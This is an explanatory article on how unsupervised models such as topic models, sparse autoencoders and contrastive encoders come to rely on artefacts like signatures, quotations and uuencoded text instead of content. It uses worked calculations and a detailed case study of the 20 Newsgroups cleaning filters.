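# How unsupervised models learn artefacts, signatures and formatting instead of content

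## What counts as a shortcut in a learned feature

Unsupervised learning trains a model on data without human labels for the thing one wants to know. Researchers have used it to look for subtypes of cancer and to work through historical archives too large for anyone to read. The model computes quantities from its input, called learned features. To understand a feature, a user looks at the items on which it is highest and names it. The name describes the intended content, which is what the user wants the feature to track. Data also contain artefacts, which are traces of how people wrote, collected or processed them. A shortcut is an artefact that a feature relies on instead of the intended content.

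In an invented example, a researcher trains a model on several thousand posts from online discussion groups, finds a feature that is high on arguments about the existence of God, and names it "atheism". Most of those posts come from one prolific member, who ends every message with the same four lines: a name, an employer, a telephone number and a joke. The feature is just as high when this member writes to a motorcycle group about a leaking carburettor, but it stays near zero when a stranger argues at length that there is no god. The feature tracks the signature, but reading the top-ranked posts would not have revealed this, because those posts really are about atheism.

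### The models and their features

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. With K topics, the probability of word w in document d is

p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) · β(k, w),

where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in the document and β(k, w) is the probability of the word under that topic. Training adjusts both sets of numbers until the mixtures fit the word counts. The user then reads the ten or twenty most probable words of a topic and supplies a title.

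An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text or image, built so that similar items lie close together. A feature of an embedding may be a direction in it (a weighted sum of the numbers) or the similarity between two items. Many embeddings come from contrastive training, which pulls together two views of one item and pushes different items apart. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined several image models, including two trained this way, SimCLR and CLIP. SimCLR makes its two views by cropping, recolouring and blurring a single picture. CLIP pairs a picture with the text that accompanies it on the internet. In both models, only the choice of views specifies which similarities matter.

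A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as its data the internal activity of a model that already exists. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers, h. The SAE rewrites h as a sum of a few active units from a large set, and each unit is a latent. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an encoder E computes the latents z = E(h), a decoder D rebuilds the activity from them, and training minimises the average of

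‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity among the latents, so that most of them stay at zero on any one input. Analysts name a latent much as they name a topic, by collecting the inputs on which it is most active.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test what information the activity holds, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Training a probe requires labels, which the model under study may never have seen.

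### A definition that needs no labels

Testers of language software often change one detail of a text and check whether the output changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalises this test. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed had some irrelevant attribute taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change a sentiment score. The paper is concerned with predictors of labels, but the equation contains no label, so the condition applies equally well to a topic share or a latent.

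Failing the condition does not yet make an artefact a shortcut. A feature might respond strongly to atheism and slightly to the signature, and most users would put up with that. The reverse edit settles the matter. Write x(c, a) for an item with content c and artefact a, and φ for the feature. Two averages then describe it:

A = average of |φ(x(c, a)) − φ(x(c, a′))|, the change when only the artefact changes;

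C = average of |φ(x(c, a)) − φ(x(c′, a))|, the change when only the content changes.

The artefact is a shortcut for φ when A is large and C is small. Suppose the invented feature is at 0.80 on one of the prolific member's posts about God. Removing the four closing lines lowers it to 0.10, so A is large. Keeping those lines but replacing the text above them with text about a carburettor lowers it only to 0.78, so C is small. Most real features will fall between these extremes, and "large" has to be judged against the feature's ordinary range.

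Measuring correlations cannot replace editing the items. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) showed that invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that these independences do not bound how far a predictor is from invariance. If a signature raised a feature on half the posts and lowered it equally on the rest, the feature's average would be the same with and without signatures, even though adding or removing the signature would change the feature's value on every post. Editing is also difficult, because it requires changing one part of an item without changing the other. This is easiest with a planted cue, an artefact that experimenters add on purpose.

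### How supervised learning defines it

When labels exist, the usual definition of a shortcut compares training with deployment. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part.

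One example is predicting which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values without reordering them does not affect how the algorithms behave. However, it changes many of the descriptors, the numbers that describe the problem to the predictor. A predictor with the full set of descriptors had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. Part of its original score therefore came from information that the algorithms ignore.

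A feature learned without labels has no target and often no single deployment. Kauffmann and colleagues stress that one unsupervised representation may feed many later tasks, each of which can inherit its flaws. The two definitions can also disagree. If the prolific member goes on writing about atheism and little else, the signature stays informative after training, so it is not spurious under the supervised definition. The edits still show that the feature relies on it. The feature will stop working if a user moves it to another forum, though this may not matter to someone who only counts posts in the original group.

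Even supervised learning has no agreed definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. They add a fourth, which compares two features using pairs of items that differ in the first but not the second, and pairs that differ in the second but not the first. The feature whose differences push the model further towards wrongly separating items is the shortcut relative to the other. This comparison resembles A and C above, except that it scores the model against true labels. The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a fully correct feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative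 to that feature.

There is no formula for deciding which part of an item is content, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the research literature and found that few papers called a correlation spurious on formal causal grounds. Authors objected instead that it was irrelevant to the task, that it failed on new data, that a human would not have used it, or that it was harmful. One of their illustrations is a pneumonia detector that detected the small metal token radiology technicians place at the edge of an X-ray, in positions that vary by hospital. All four objections apply to this case. The edit-based definition covers only the objection about relevance, and it depends on the user to specify what is relevant.

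### Present, readable, depended on

Reports of shortcuts often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that an artefact is present in the data, that it can be read from a representation, and that a feature or some later use of the representation depends on the artefact.

Counting can show that a cue is linked to a label in the training data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that annotators labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither, the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this does not reveal whether a model trained on the collection uses the word. They had one language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while keeping the meaning, had a second model check the rewrites, and measured how much a classifier's prediction changed. Of ten cues with a solid statistical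 link to a label, the classifier BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, on six. The same procedure found no dependence in sentiment classification. Some rewrites removed several cues at once, so an effect attributed to one cue may belong to another, but the results still show that a cue can be present in the data without a model depending on it.

A probe measures whether a label can be read from a model's internal activity, so a high score can mislead about what the probe has found. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three test collections, one for deductive, one for inductive and one for abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the collection did equally well, because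 each type came from only one collection. After the researchers subtracted everything that the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. The experiment does show that the original 100% was not evidence that the probe had detected reasoning type. But it can't show that format explains all of the separation, because type and collection matched exactly, so the subtraction would also have removed any trace of reasoning type.

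A probe can detect a signature in an embedding even when a given learned feature does not depend on it. Suppose that adding the signature shifts the embedding by a vector δ. A probe can detect the signature if some direction w has a sizeable product w · δ. A feature that is itself a direction u changes by u · δ, which may be zero even when w · δ is large. In that case the signature does not affect the feature, but it may still affect a search engine that compares whole embeddings.

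Experiments have found information that is readable at a layer where intervening has no effect on the output, and activity that affects the output even though probes can read little from it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on the output. Effects began near layer 36. This result comes from one model and 28 synthetic base conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the opposite pattern in image models that count objects. At some middle-layer positions, swapping the activity flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

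Philosophers draw a similar distinction. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activity represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The dispute matters for the invented feature. Its high value on the carburettor post is an error if the feature represents atheism but correct if it represents the signature, so this apparent error cannot by itself show which of the two the feature represents.

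### Four kinds of cue

Unusual tokens are one kind of artefact. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and developers often build the vocabulary from a different body of text than the one they train on. Some entries therefore hardly occur in training; Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call them glitch tokens. One is " davidjl", which the blogger Willison suggests comes from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum whose members count upwards together. GPT-4 produced things like "JDL" when asked to repeat the string. The forum post *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch Token Archaeology* traces other such tokens to web-shop code and video-game logs. These origins show that the strings were once common in somebody's data, but not whether a given feature relies on them.

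A reply that quotes the message it answers contains the other writer's vocabulary, along with the marks that set off the quoted text. Barez and colleagues recall that early researchers who inspected text models by hand found single neurons that tracked quotes, brackets and line length.

Signatures and names identify people, but names may also carry content. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a film review in which replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the predicted star rating. The name is a clue to the film's genre, and whether a model should use genre to predict the rating depends on the application.

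Formatting and processing traces include the number of answer options in a test question, the annotations on an X-ray and the method used to shrink an image. Kauffmann and colleagues found that a medical image model treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text-like markings.

The kinds overlap (" davidjl" is a token and a name), and cues of every kind may point to a document's source, meaning its author, website, court or collection. In authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text, a signature is the best evidence and the subject matter is a distraction. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes systems that tie an author's identity to favourite topics instead of style, and proposes separate encoders for style and content to prevent this. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM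 log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes whether the two can be fully separated as an open question, citing a study by Mikros and Argiri in which many style measures that were neutral in theory correlated with topic. A habit of phrasing that belongs to both the writer and the subject can't be separated from the content as cleanly as a four-line signature can, so A and C can only be estimated roughly for such cues.

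## Why an objective without labels can favour an artefact

Every unsupervised method has an objective, a number that training minimises or maximises. The objective depends only on the data and the model, not on what the user wants a feature to track. It may measure how widely the data spread along a direction, how accurately a model can rebuild its input, or how often the model can match two pieces of the same item. Learning an artefact can improve each of these measures, and short calculations show how common or how strong the artefact has to be.

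### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, ranks them by variance and keeps the first few. Suppose that a marker, such as a signature, appears in a share p of documents and shifts each of their embeddings by a distance a in one fixed direction. Along that direction, a document sits at a with probability p and at 0 otherwise. The mean is ap and the mean square is a²p, so the variance is

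a²p − (ap)² = a²p(1 − p).

With a = 2 and p = 0.3, the marker's variance is 0.84. A content direction with a variance of 0.64 ranks lower, so an analyst who keeps only one component gets the marker. With p = 0.01, the marker's variance is 0.04, and the analyst gets the content. A marker in nearly every document also ranks low, because a shift that all documents share does not separate them. At a = 2, the marker outranks this content direction only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

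The example assumes that the shift is the same in every document, nothing else varies along its direction, the marker is independent of the content, and the marker's direction is at right angles to the content's. If the marker and the content are correlated, the components mix them. With p = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the first component points 37 degrees away from the marker's direction and 53 degrees away from the content's, so neither "marker" nor "content" would be an accurate name for it. An analyst who keeps enough components retains the information about both, but their ranking still reflects only strength and frequency. Word counts can also inflate an artefact's strength, because a name that occurs once in a document tends to occur there again.

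### Sparse autoencoders

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that principal components are the best solution for an autoencoder with a linear encoder, a linear decoder and few latents. An SAE may have more latents than its input has dimensions, and its standard loss includes the penalty λ on their activity.

Take an input that contains a cue of size a, and a latent whose decoder direction matches the cue. If the latent takes the value z, the cue contributes

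(a − z)² + λz

to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Without the latent, the model fails to rebuild the cue and the loss is a². The latent therefore saves

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

each time the cue occurs. For a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the latent takes the value 1.75 and saves 3.06.

Rarity still matters, because the average saving per document is p(a − λ/2)². For a cue in 1% of documents this is 0.031, less than the variance of 0.04 that the principal components missed. An SAE can still learn the cue because it may have many thousands of latents, whereas an analyst may keep only ten principal components. A latent also adds nothing to the penalty on documents where it is inactive. A content pattern of size 1 in 3% of documents would save only 0.017 on average, so the cue would get a latent first, even though the pattern is three times as common.

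This calculation assumes that decoder directions have length 1 (otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by lengthening the direction and shrinking z), that the encoder detects the cue without error, that no other latent already reconstructs it, and that an unused latent is available. It also treats the cue separately from the content. Suppose instead that a signature of size 2 always accompanies a subject of size 1, and that their directions are at right angles. Two separate latents reduce the objective by 3.06 + 0.56 = 3.62. A single latent along their sum, which has size √5, reduces it by (√5 − 0.25)² = 3.94. The penalty therefore favours a single latent that combines the signature with the subject.

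The predicted loss of strength, from a to a − λ/2, also appears in trained SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) fixed which latents were active on each input and adjusted only their strengths to improve the reconstruction. In the penalised SAE, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the K most active latents, the average strength did not change. The saving from a cue in a TopK SAE is a², as long as the cue's latent is among those K.

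### Contrastive training

In contrastive training, a model has to pick an item's true partner from a batch of N candidates. The InfoNCE loss, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, is the average of

−log [ exp s(x, x⁺) / Σⱼ exp s(x, xⱼ) ],

where s is a similarity score, x⁺ is the partner, and the sum runs over all N candidates. Van den Oord and colleagues show that log N minus this loss is a lower bound on the information that the two views share. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the bound cannot exceed log N. With 1,024 candidates that is 10 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one of them. Two views of a photograph probably share far more, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out, so a model can solve the task with a small part of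 what they share.

Author identity can be enough to match two views. Suppose the views are two passages from one forum post, and the 1,024 posts in a batch come from 1,024 different authors. A model that recognises the author in both passages always finds the match, so learning the subject would not lower the loss any further. If the batch held four posts from each of 256 authors, identity would supply 8 of the 10 bits needed to find the match, and the other 2 would have to come from something else. If one author had written all the posts, identity would supply none.

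The example works only if each passage reveals its author and the model can push the scores far enough apart to bring the loss near zero. It shows that the author's identity is sufficient, not that it is necessary, since the subject would work equally well if all 1,024 posts had different subjects.

Van den Oord and colleagues ran a relevant comparison on recorded speech, where the speaker corresponds to the author of a text. Their model predicted the next 120 milliseconds of a recording by choosing among candidates. When the wrong candidates came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, a linear classifier could identify the phone (the speech sound, one of 41) from the model's features with 57.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 64.6% when the wrong candidates came from other recordings by the same speaker, so that the voice no longer helped the model choose. Adding wrong candidates from the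 current recording, which also share the voice, to the mixed set raised its accuracy to 64.6% as well. The main model's features still held information about both the phone and the speaker, which a classifier could identify with 64.6% and 97.4% accuracy respectively.

Developers of text embeddings apply the same reasoning to websites and collections. *Nomic Embed* (2024) describes filling each batch from a single data source to discourage source-specific shortcuts. In *Arctic-Embed*, Merrick, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on pairs of queries and documents. With batches of 16,384 pairs, the model scored 46.97 on a standard set of search tasks when each batch came from one source and 43.74 when sources were mixed. With single-source batches a quarter of that size, it still scored 45.36. These scores fit the bit-counting argument but do not establish that the mixed-batch model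 learned to recognise sources. Documents from one source also resemble each other in subject, so single-source batches may help because the wrong answers are harder to rule out.

### Limits on identification

More data would not remove this ambiguity. Disentanglement is the attempt to learn a representation in which each underlying factor of the data has its own coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any set of two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many reversible transformations f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

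A simple case uses two independent factors with the standard bell-curve distribution, content c and artefact a. Define

u = (c + a)/√2 and v = (c − a)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same distribution. Any process that generates documents from c and a can be rewritten to generate exactly the same documents from u and v. A method that uses only the documents cannot determine which pair generated them, and features that match one pair must mix the other. Even a method that recovered c and a could not determine which of them the user regards as content.

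The theorem establishes that recovering the true factors without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. It covers arbitrary ways of generating data from independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. A method may still succeed on real data if the data's structure suits it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also notes that some models may naturally converge on the true factors. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

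SAEs assume sparsity, and the exact form of that assumption affects what they find. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports five training runs on the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. With a TopK SAE, pairs of runs shared on average 6.4% of their 50 most important latents. Adding a penalty on activity raised this to 94.9%. GPT-2's activity has one dominant direction. TopK latents can rebuild it equally well in many ways, but the penalty favours latents aligned with it. Because the penalty alone can produce agreement between runs, such agreement does not show that the latents track content.

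Contrastive methods add a different assumption through their augmentations, the edits that produce the two views. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, model each item as x = f(c, s), where augmentation may change s but never c. They call c "content" and s "style". Training then looks for an encoder g that minimises

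average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the augmented item and H is entropy, which here measures how evenly the outputs are spread. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises this quantity satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some reversible h, so it retains all of c and nothing else. If the output depended on s, some augmentations would change it and the first term would exceed zero. If the encoder discarded part of c, its outputs could not be as evenly spread as possible.

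In this theorem, content means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, regardless of what the user intends. A signature that appears in both views counts as content, and ideal training preserves it in full. If the augmentation often removes or replaces the signature, it counts as style, and ideal training discards it. An author's spelling and favourite words usually survive cropping, so ideal training would keep them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge caution in medical imaging because the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content and what counts as style.

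The proof assumes that f is smooth and reversible, that the factors are continuous, and that almost every combination of content and style has a positive probability density. Every style factor must sometimes change, and the encoder's output must have as many dimensions as c. The result holds for unlimited data and a perfect optimum. Text violates several of these conditions because words are discrete and many combinations of author and subject never occur, as when an author writes only about atheism.

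In simulations that satisfied the conditions, the encoder recovered the content almost perfectly. Style could also be predicted from the encoder's output with an R² of 0.80 when the simulation made style depend on content. The R² was 0.07 when the two were independent and every style factor changed. A probe may therefore detect an artefact in an embedding even if the embedding encodes only content that correlates with the artefact.

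Results were less favourable on rendered images of seven kinds of object. Cropping does not change the kind of object, so the theorem predicts that the encoder will retain it. But when small crops were the only augmentation, a classifier identified the object with a score of 0.14, about the same as guessing, while the background colour could be recovered perfectly (R² = 1.00). Adding colour distortion raised the object score to 1.00 and lowered the R² for background colour to 0.02. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder had used shortcuts, and that ordinary image edits violate the theorem's assumptions, for instance by changing several factors together.

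### Simplicity bias and feature suppression

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define an encoder as suppressing a feature of the data if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. They prove that, with independent, uniformly distributed features and an unlimited number of candidates, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it suppresses a given feature or fully distinguishes its values. Better optimisation alone therefore cannot prevent suppression.

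Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the candidate images harder to tell apart improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured how little added information it takes to suppress the image content. They attached a random number to each image as extra channels and did not augment those channels, so both views carried the same number. On small colour photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss did not prevent this. Each additional bit doubles the number of images that the random number can distinguish, and they estimated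 that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion.

The same extra bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by rebuilding its input. The calculations above suggest that this is because rebuilding the random number does not reduce the error on the picture, so the model can still lower its loss by learning the picture. In contrastive training, the random number can bring the loss close to its minimum, so learning anything else lowers it little further.

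When several solutions fit equally well, training tends to reach a simple one, such as one with small weights. This tendency is called simplicity bias. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed a linear encoder with too few dimensions to represent every feature. Some of the encoders with the lowest loss keep the feature that defines an item's class. Among these lowest-loss encoders, the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features with the highest variance, and drops the class feature if it is not one of them. In their set-up, the variance of an irrelevant feature is its squared strength multiplied by the share of items that have it, so strength and frequency determine whether the encoder keeps it, much as they do for principal components.

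A larger embedding should then help, and in experiments by Xue and colleagues it did. On photographs with one random bit attached, accuracy on broad classes rose from 23.53% to 57.40% as the network's width went from 4 to 128. Some of that gain may come from the wider network's greater capacity. They also prove that a larger embedding does not help when there are so many irrelevant features that each item has its own, and augmentation disturbs the class feature but not the irrelevant ones. A forum in which every post has a different author and an intact signature would come close to this case. The proofs concern the solution with the smallest weights, and researchers still disagree about whether ordinary training reaches it in such problems.

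Supervised training has a similar bias at the start. Li and colleagues prove that a simplified network learns features with higher explained variance first. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour quickly, and shape became dominant only later. The labels exposed the cases where colour gave the wrong answer. In contrastive training, a signature that correctly matches two passages of a post causes no such errors, so training does not correct the model's reliance on it.

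*Feature Dropout* (2022) examines the idea that augmentations help by preventing one feature from suppressing others, rather than by teaching the model which changes to ignore, as is usually assumed. The choice of batch can have a similar effect. Robinson and colleagues prove, under the same conditions as before, that if all items in a batch share the value of some feature, every optimal encoder suppresses that feature. Drawing each batch from a single author would therefore remove author identity from the embedding, but it would also remove the subject if each author wrote about only one.

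## Newsgroup posts: what signatures and quotations reveal after cleaning

20 Newsgroups is a close real counterpart to the invented forum with its prolific member. It contains about 18,000 posts sent in 1993 to twenty discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. The groups include alt.atheism, sci.space, rec.motorcycles and misc.forsale. Researchers use the collection to test methods for classifying and clustering text, and treat the group's name as the post's topic. Each file holds a complete message, with headers that give the sender, subject and sending machine, and a body that may quote earlier messages and end with a signature.

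The scores that show how much this metadata helps come from supervised classifiers, trained with the group names as labels. They show which cues a model could use, but not which ones an unsupervised model would use. Published topic models of the same posts provide direct evidence for some cues.

### Scores with and without metadata

The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, ran a small demonstration for its documentation. In scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, they took four groups (alt.atheism, talk.religion.misc, comp.graphics and sci.space), trained a classifier on 2,034 posts and tested it on posts from a later period. The classifier, multinomial naive Bayes, estimates a probability β(g, w) for every word w in every group g. It assigns a post to the group with the highest value of

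log P(g) + Σ n(w) · log β(g, w),

where the sum runs over the words of the post, P(g) is the group's share of the training posts, and n(w) is the word's count, scaled down if the word occurs in many posts. Each group thus has a distribution over words, as a topic does in a topic model, but here the labels determine which posts each distribution describes.

The developers measured success with the macro F-score, which is the average of the F-scores for the four groups. A group's F-score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of posts assigned to the group that belong there, and recall R is the share of the group's posts that the classifier assigns to it.

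| Training posts | Test posts | Macro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Headers, signatures and quotations removed | 0.773 |
| Headers, signatures and quotations removed | Headers, signatures and quotations removed | 0.770 |

The words with the highest weights help to explain the drop. For alt.atheism they include "god" and "atheists", but also "keith", "caltech", "livesey" and "sgi". Keith Allan Schneider wrote from an address at caltech.edu, and Jon Livesey from one at sgi.com. The list for talk.religion.misc contains "sandvik", the surname of another poster, and "article", which comes from the stock opening of a reply ("In article", a message number, a name and "wrote:"). The list for comp.graphics contains "organization", "subject" and "lines", which are the names of header fields.

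A high weight in naive Bayes means only that a word is common in the group. The words "edu" and "com" are on all four lists, which does not show that they separate the groups. A newer scikit-learn demonstration, *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, avoids this problem by using a linear classifier, whose weights show how far each word pushes a post towards one group and away from the others. Before the metadata was removed, the five most influential words for alt.atheism were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". To trace "caltech", the developers printed a training post that contains it. The word is in the line that introduces a quotation from Schneider in a post by Livesey. After filtering, the top five were "don" (probably what remains of "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post".

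Artefacts explain only part of the drop of 0.11, because quoted passages also contain words about the subject. Most of Livesey's post, for example, is quoted from an earlier argument about whether animals can be moral. In the newer demonstration, filtering reduced the vocabulary from 7,831 words to 5,316. Some of the lost words must have been names and addresses, but the filter deleted so much text that it also removed content.

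Retraining on filtered posts changed the score by only 0.003. Naive Bayes estimates each word's probability by counting, so it still learns that "atheists" is informative even when the posts contain a strong cue such as "caltech". This may be why the classifier had little more to learn from the filtered posts. A contrastive encoder, however, may never learn the subject if it can match passages by their author.

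### How the filters work

The developers added the filters after noticing that "nntp", "posting" and "host" were among the most informative words for many classifiers. They explain in scikit-learn's *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text* that the header line NNTP-Posting-Host, which names the sending machine, is more frequent in some groups than in others. They also point out that a signature identifies the person who wrote the post, and therefore the group.

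The source code is short enough to follow by hand. A copy of version 1.7.2, Debian's *_twenty_newsgroups.py*, is in the public archive of the Debian operating system. If a user asks for all three filters, they run in this order:

1. The header filter finds the first blank line and deletes everything above it.
2. The signature filter starts at the last line and moves up until it reaches a line that is blank or contains only hyphens. It deletes that line and everything below it. If there is no such line, the post stays as it was.
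3. The quotation filter deletes every line that begins with ">", a vertical bar, "In article" or "Quoted from". It also deletes every line that contains "writes in", "writes:", "wrote:", "says:" or "said:".

Headers follow an exact standard, so the filter that removes them is reliable. The developers warn in the code that the other filters are "not always correct". In the newer demonstration, they call the filters "neither perfect nor standard" and give this as the reason for leaving them off by default.

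In an invented post, Mary Holt answers Peter Lund and quotes him twice. One quotation has his initials before the angle bracket, a style that some mail programs of the period used, and the other is in the ordinary style. After the first filter removes the header, the other two treat the remaining lines as follows.

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Peter Lund opined: | Stays, because "opined:" is not a listed phrase |
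| PL> Instinct is not morality. | Stays, because the line begins with "P" |
| > Nobody praises a spider. | Deleted, because the line begins with ">" |
| Ask any biologist. | Stays |
| (blank line) | Deleted as the start of a signature |
| Mary Holt, Physics Department | Deleted as part of a signature |

The cleaned post still contains Lund's full name, his initials and a sentence of his, all credited to Holt. Quotations marked with a colon, or with a space before the angle bracket, would also survive. If the introduction to a quotation runs over three lines, with "In article" on the first and "writes:" on the third, the filter deletes those two lines and keeps the middle one, which may well contain the quoted person's name and address.

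A longer list of patterns would catch these cases but would also delete more ordinary prose. The present rules already delete some, including a line such as "My doctor said: take an aspirin" and any line that begins "In article 2 of the Constitution". The signature filter recognises a signature only by its position, so it removes the last paragraph of a post that has no signature. If a signature contains a blank line, the filter removes only the part below that line, and the name above it may remain.

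The two filters together can also empty a post. Suppose someone quotes a message, leaves a blank line and replies in a single unsigned paragraph. The signature filter deletes the reply, and the quotation filter then deletes the quotation. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026), a study of how to turn text embeddings into a few yes-or-no features, used the filtered collection and kept only posts of at least 20 characters. That left 10,952 of the 11,314 training posts and 7,269 of the 7,532 test posts. The other 625 posts, 3.3% of the collection, had almost no text left, though a few may have been very short to begin with.

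The cleaning created a new artefact, empty posts. An embedding model gives every empty text the same embedding, so a clustering method would put these posts in one tight group. An analyst would find no common subject in their newsgroups, because the posts come from people who tend to reply in one unsigned paragraph. Discarding the empty posts, as Iacus and Qi did, removes the cluster but also removes people with that habit from the data more often than others.

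### Files posted as text

Usenet was built for text, so people converted pictures and programs to printable characters before posting them, often with uuencode. The encoded text sits in the message body, and none of the three filters is designed to remove it.

*Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* (2019) ranks the words in each newsgroup by how strongly they are tied to it, giving more weight to frequent words. The top ten words for comp.os.ms-windows.misc, a group about Microsoft Windows, are "ax", "max", "windows", "g9v", "b8f", "a86", "145", "pl", "1d9" and "34u". Only "windows" looks related to the subject.

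The other nine are what uuencode produces from a file in which one value repeats many times, as in a picture with a plain background. Take three bytes with the value 135, which is 10000111 in binary. Uuencode joins them into 24 bits and cuts these into four groups of six:

100001 111000 011110 000111 = 33, 56, 30, 7.

Uuencoding then adds 32 to each number and writes the character with that code, which gives A, X, > and an apostrophe. A long run of the value 135 therefore becomes "AX" repeated with punctuation in between, and a program that splits text at punctuation counts "ax" over and over. Every full line of uuencoded text begins with an M, which encodes the line's length, so the first "AX" on such a line becomes "max". In the same way, 157 gives "g9v", 137 gives "b8f" and 133 gives "a86".

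These strings are tied to a group, but that does not show that an unsupervised model would learn them. In a demonstration notebook for the software library ktrain, its developer applied all three filters to the whole collection and trained a topic model with 97 topics, using latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard method. The leading words of one topic were "max", "g9v", "b8f", "a86", "bhj" and "giz". It was the main topic of ten posts, counting only posts whose main topic had a share of at least 0.25.

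Ten posts out of more than 18,000 can be enough to produce a topic, because training a topic model raises the total of log p(w | d) over every occurrence of every word, so a long and repetitive post counts for far more than a short one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post containing an encoded picture repeats one string 5,000 times, and that a dedicated topic raises the string's probability in that post from 0.00001 to 0.5. The total rises by 5,000 × ln 50,000, or about 54,000. Doubling the probability of all 200 words in an ordinary post would add 200 × ln 2, or about 139, so the one encoded post adds as much to the total as about 390 ordinary posts.

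Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the strings also appear in a model that gives each post a single embedding. BERTopic clusters such embeddings and lists the words typical of each cluster. The user annamalai-s applied it to all 18,846 posts and shared the resulting model, *bertopic_newsgroup_mpnet*, online. One of its 445 topics covers 19 posts and has "ax", "max", "g9v", "b8f" and "a86" as its leading words. The model has no accompanying study, but it agrees with the ktrain result, which came from a quite different method.

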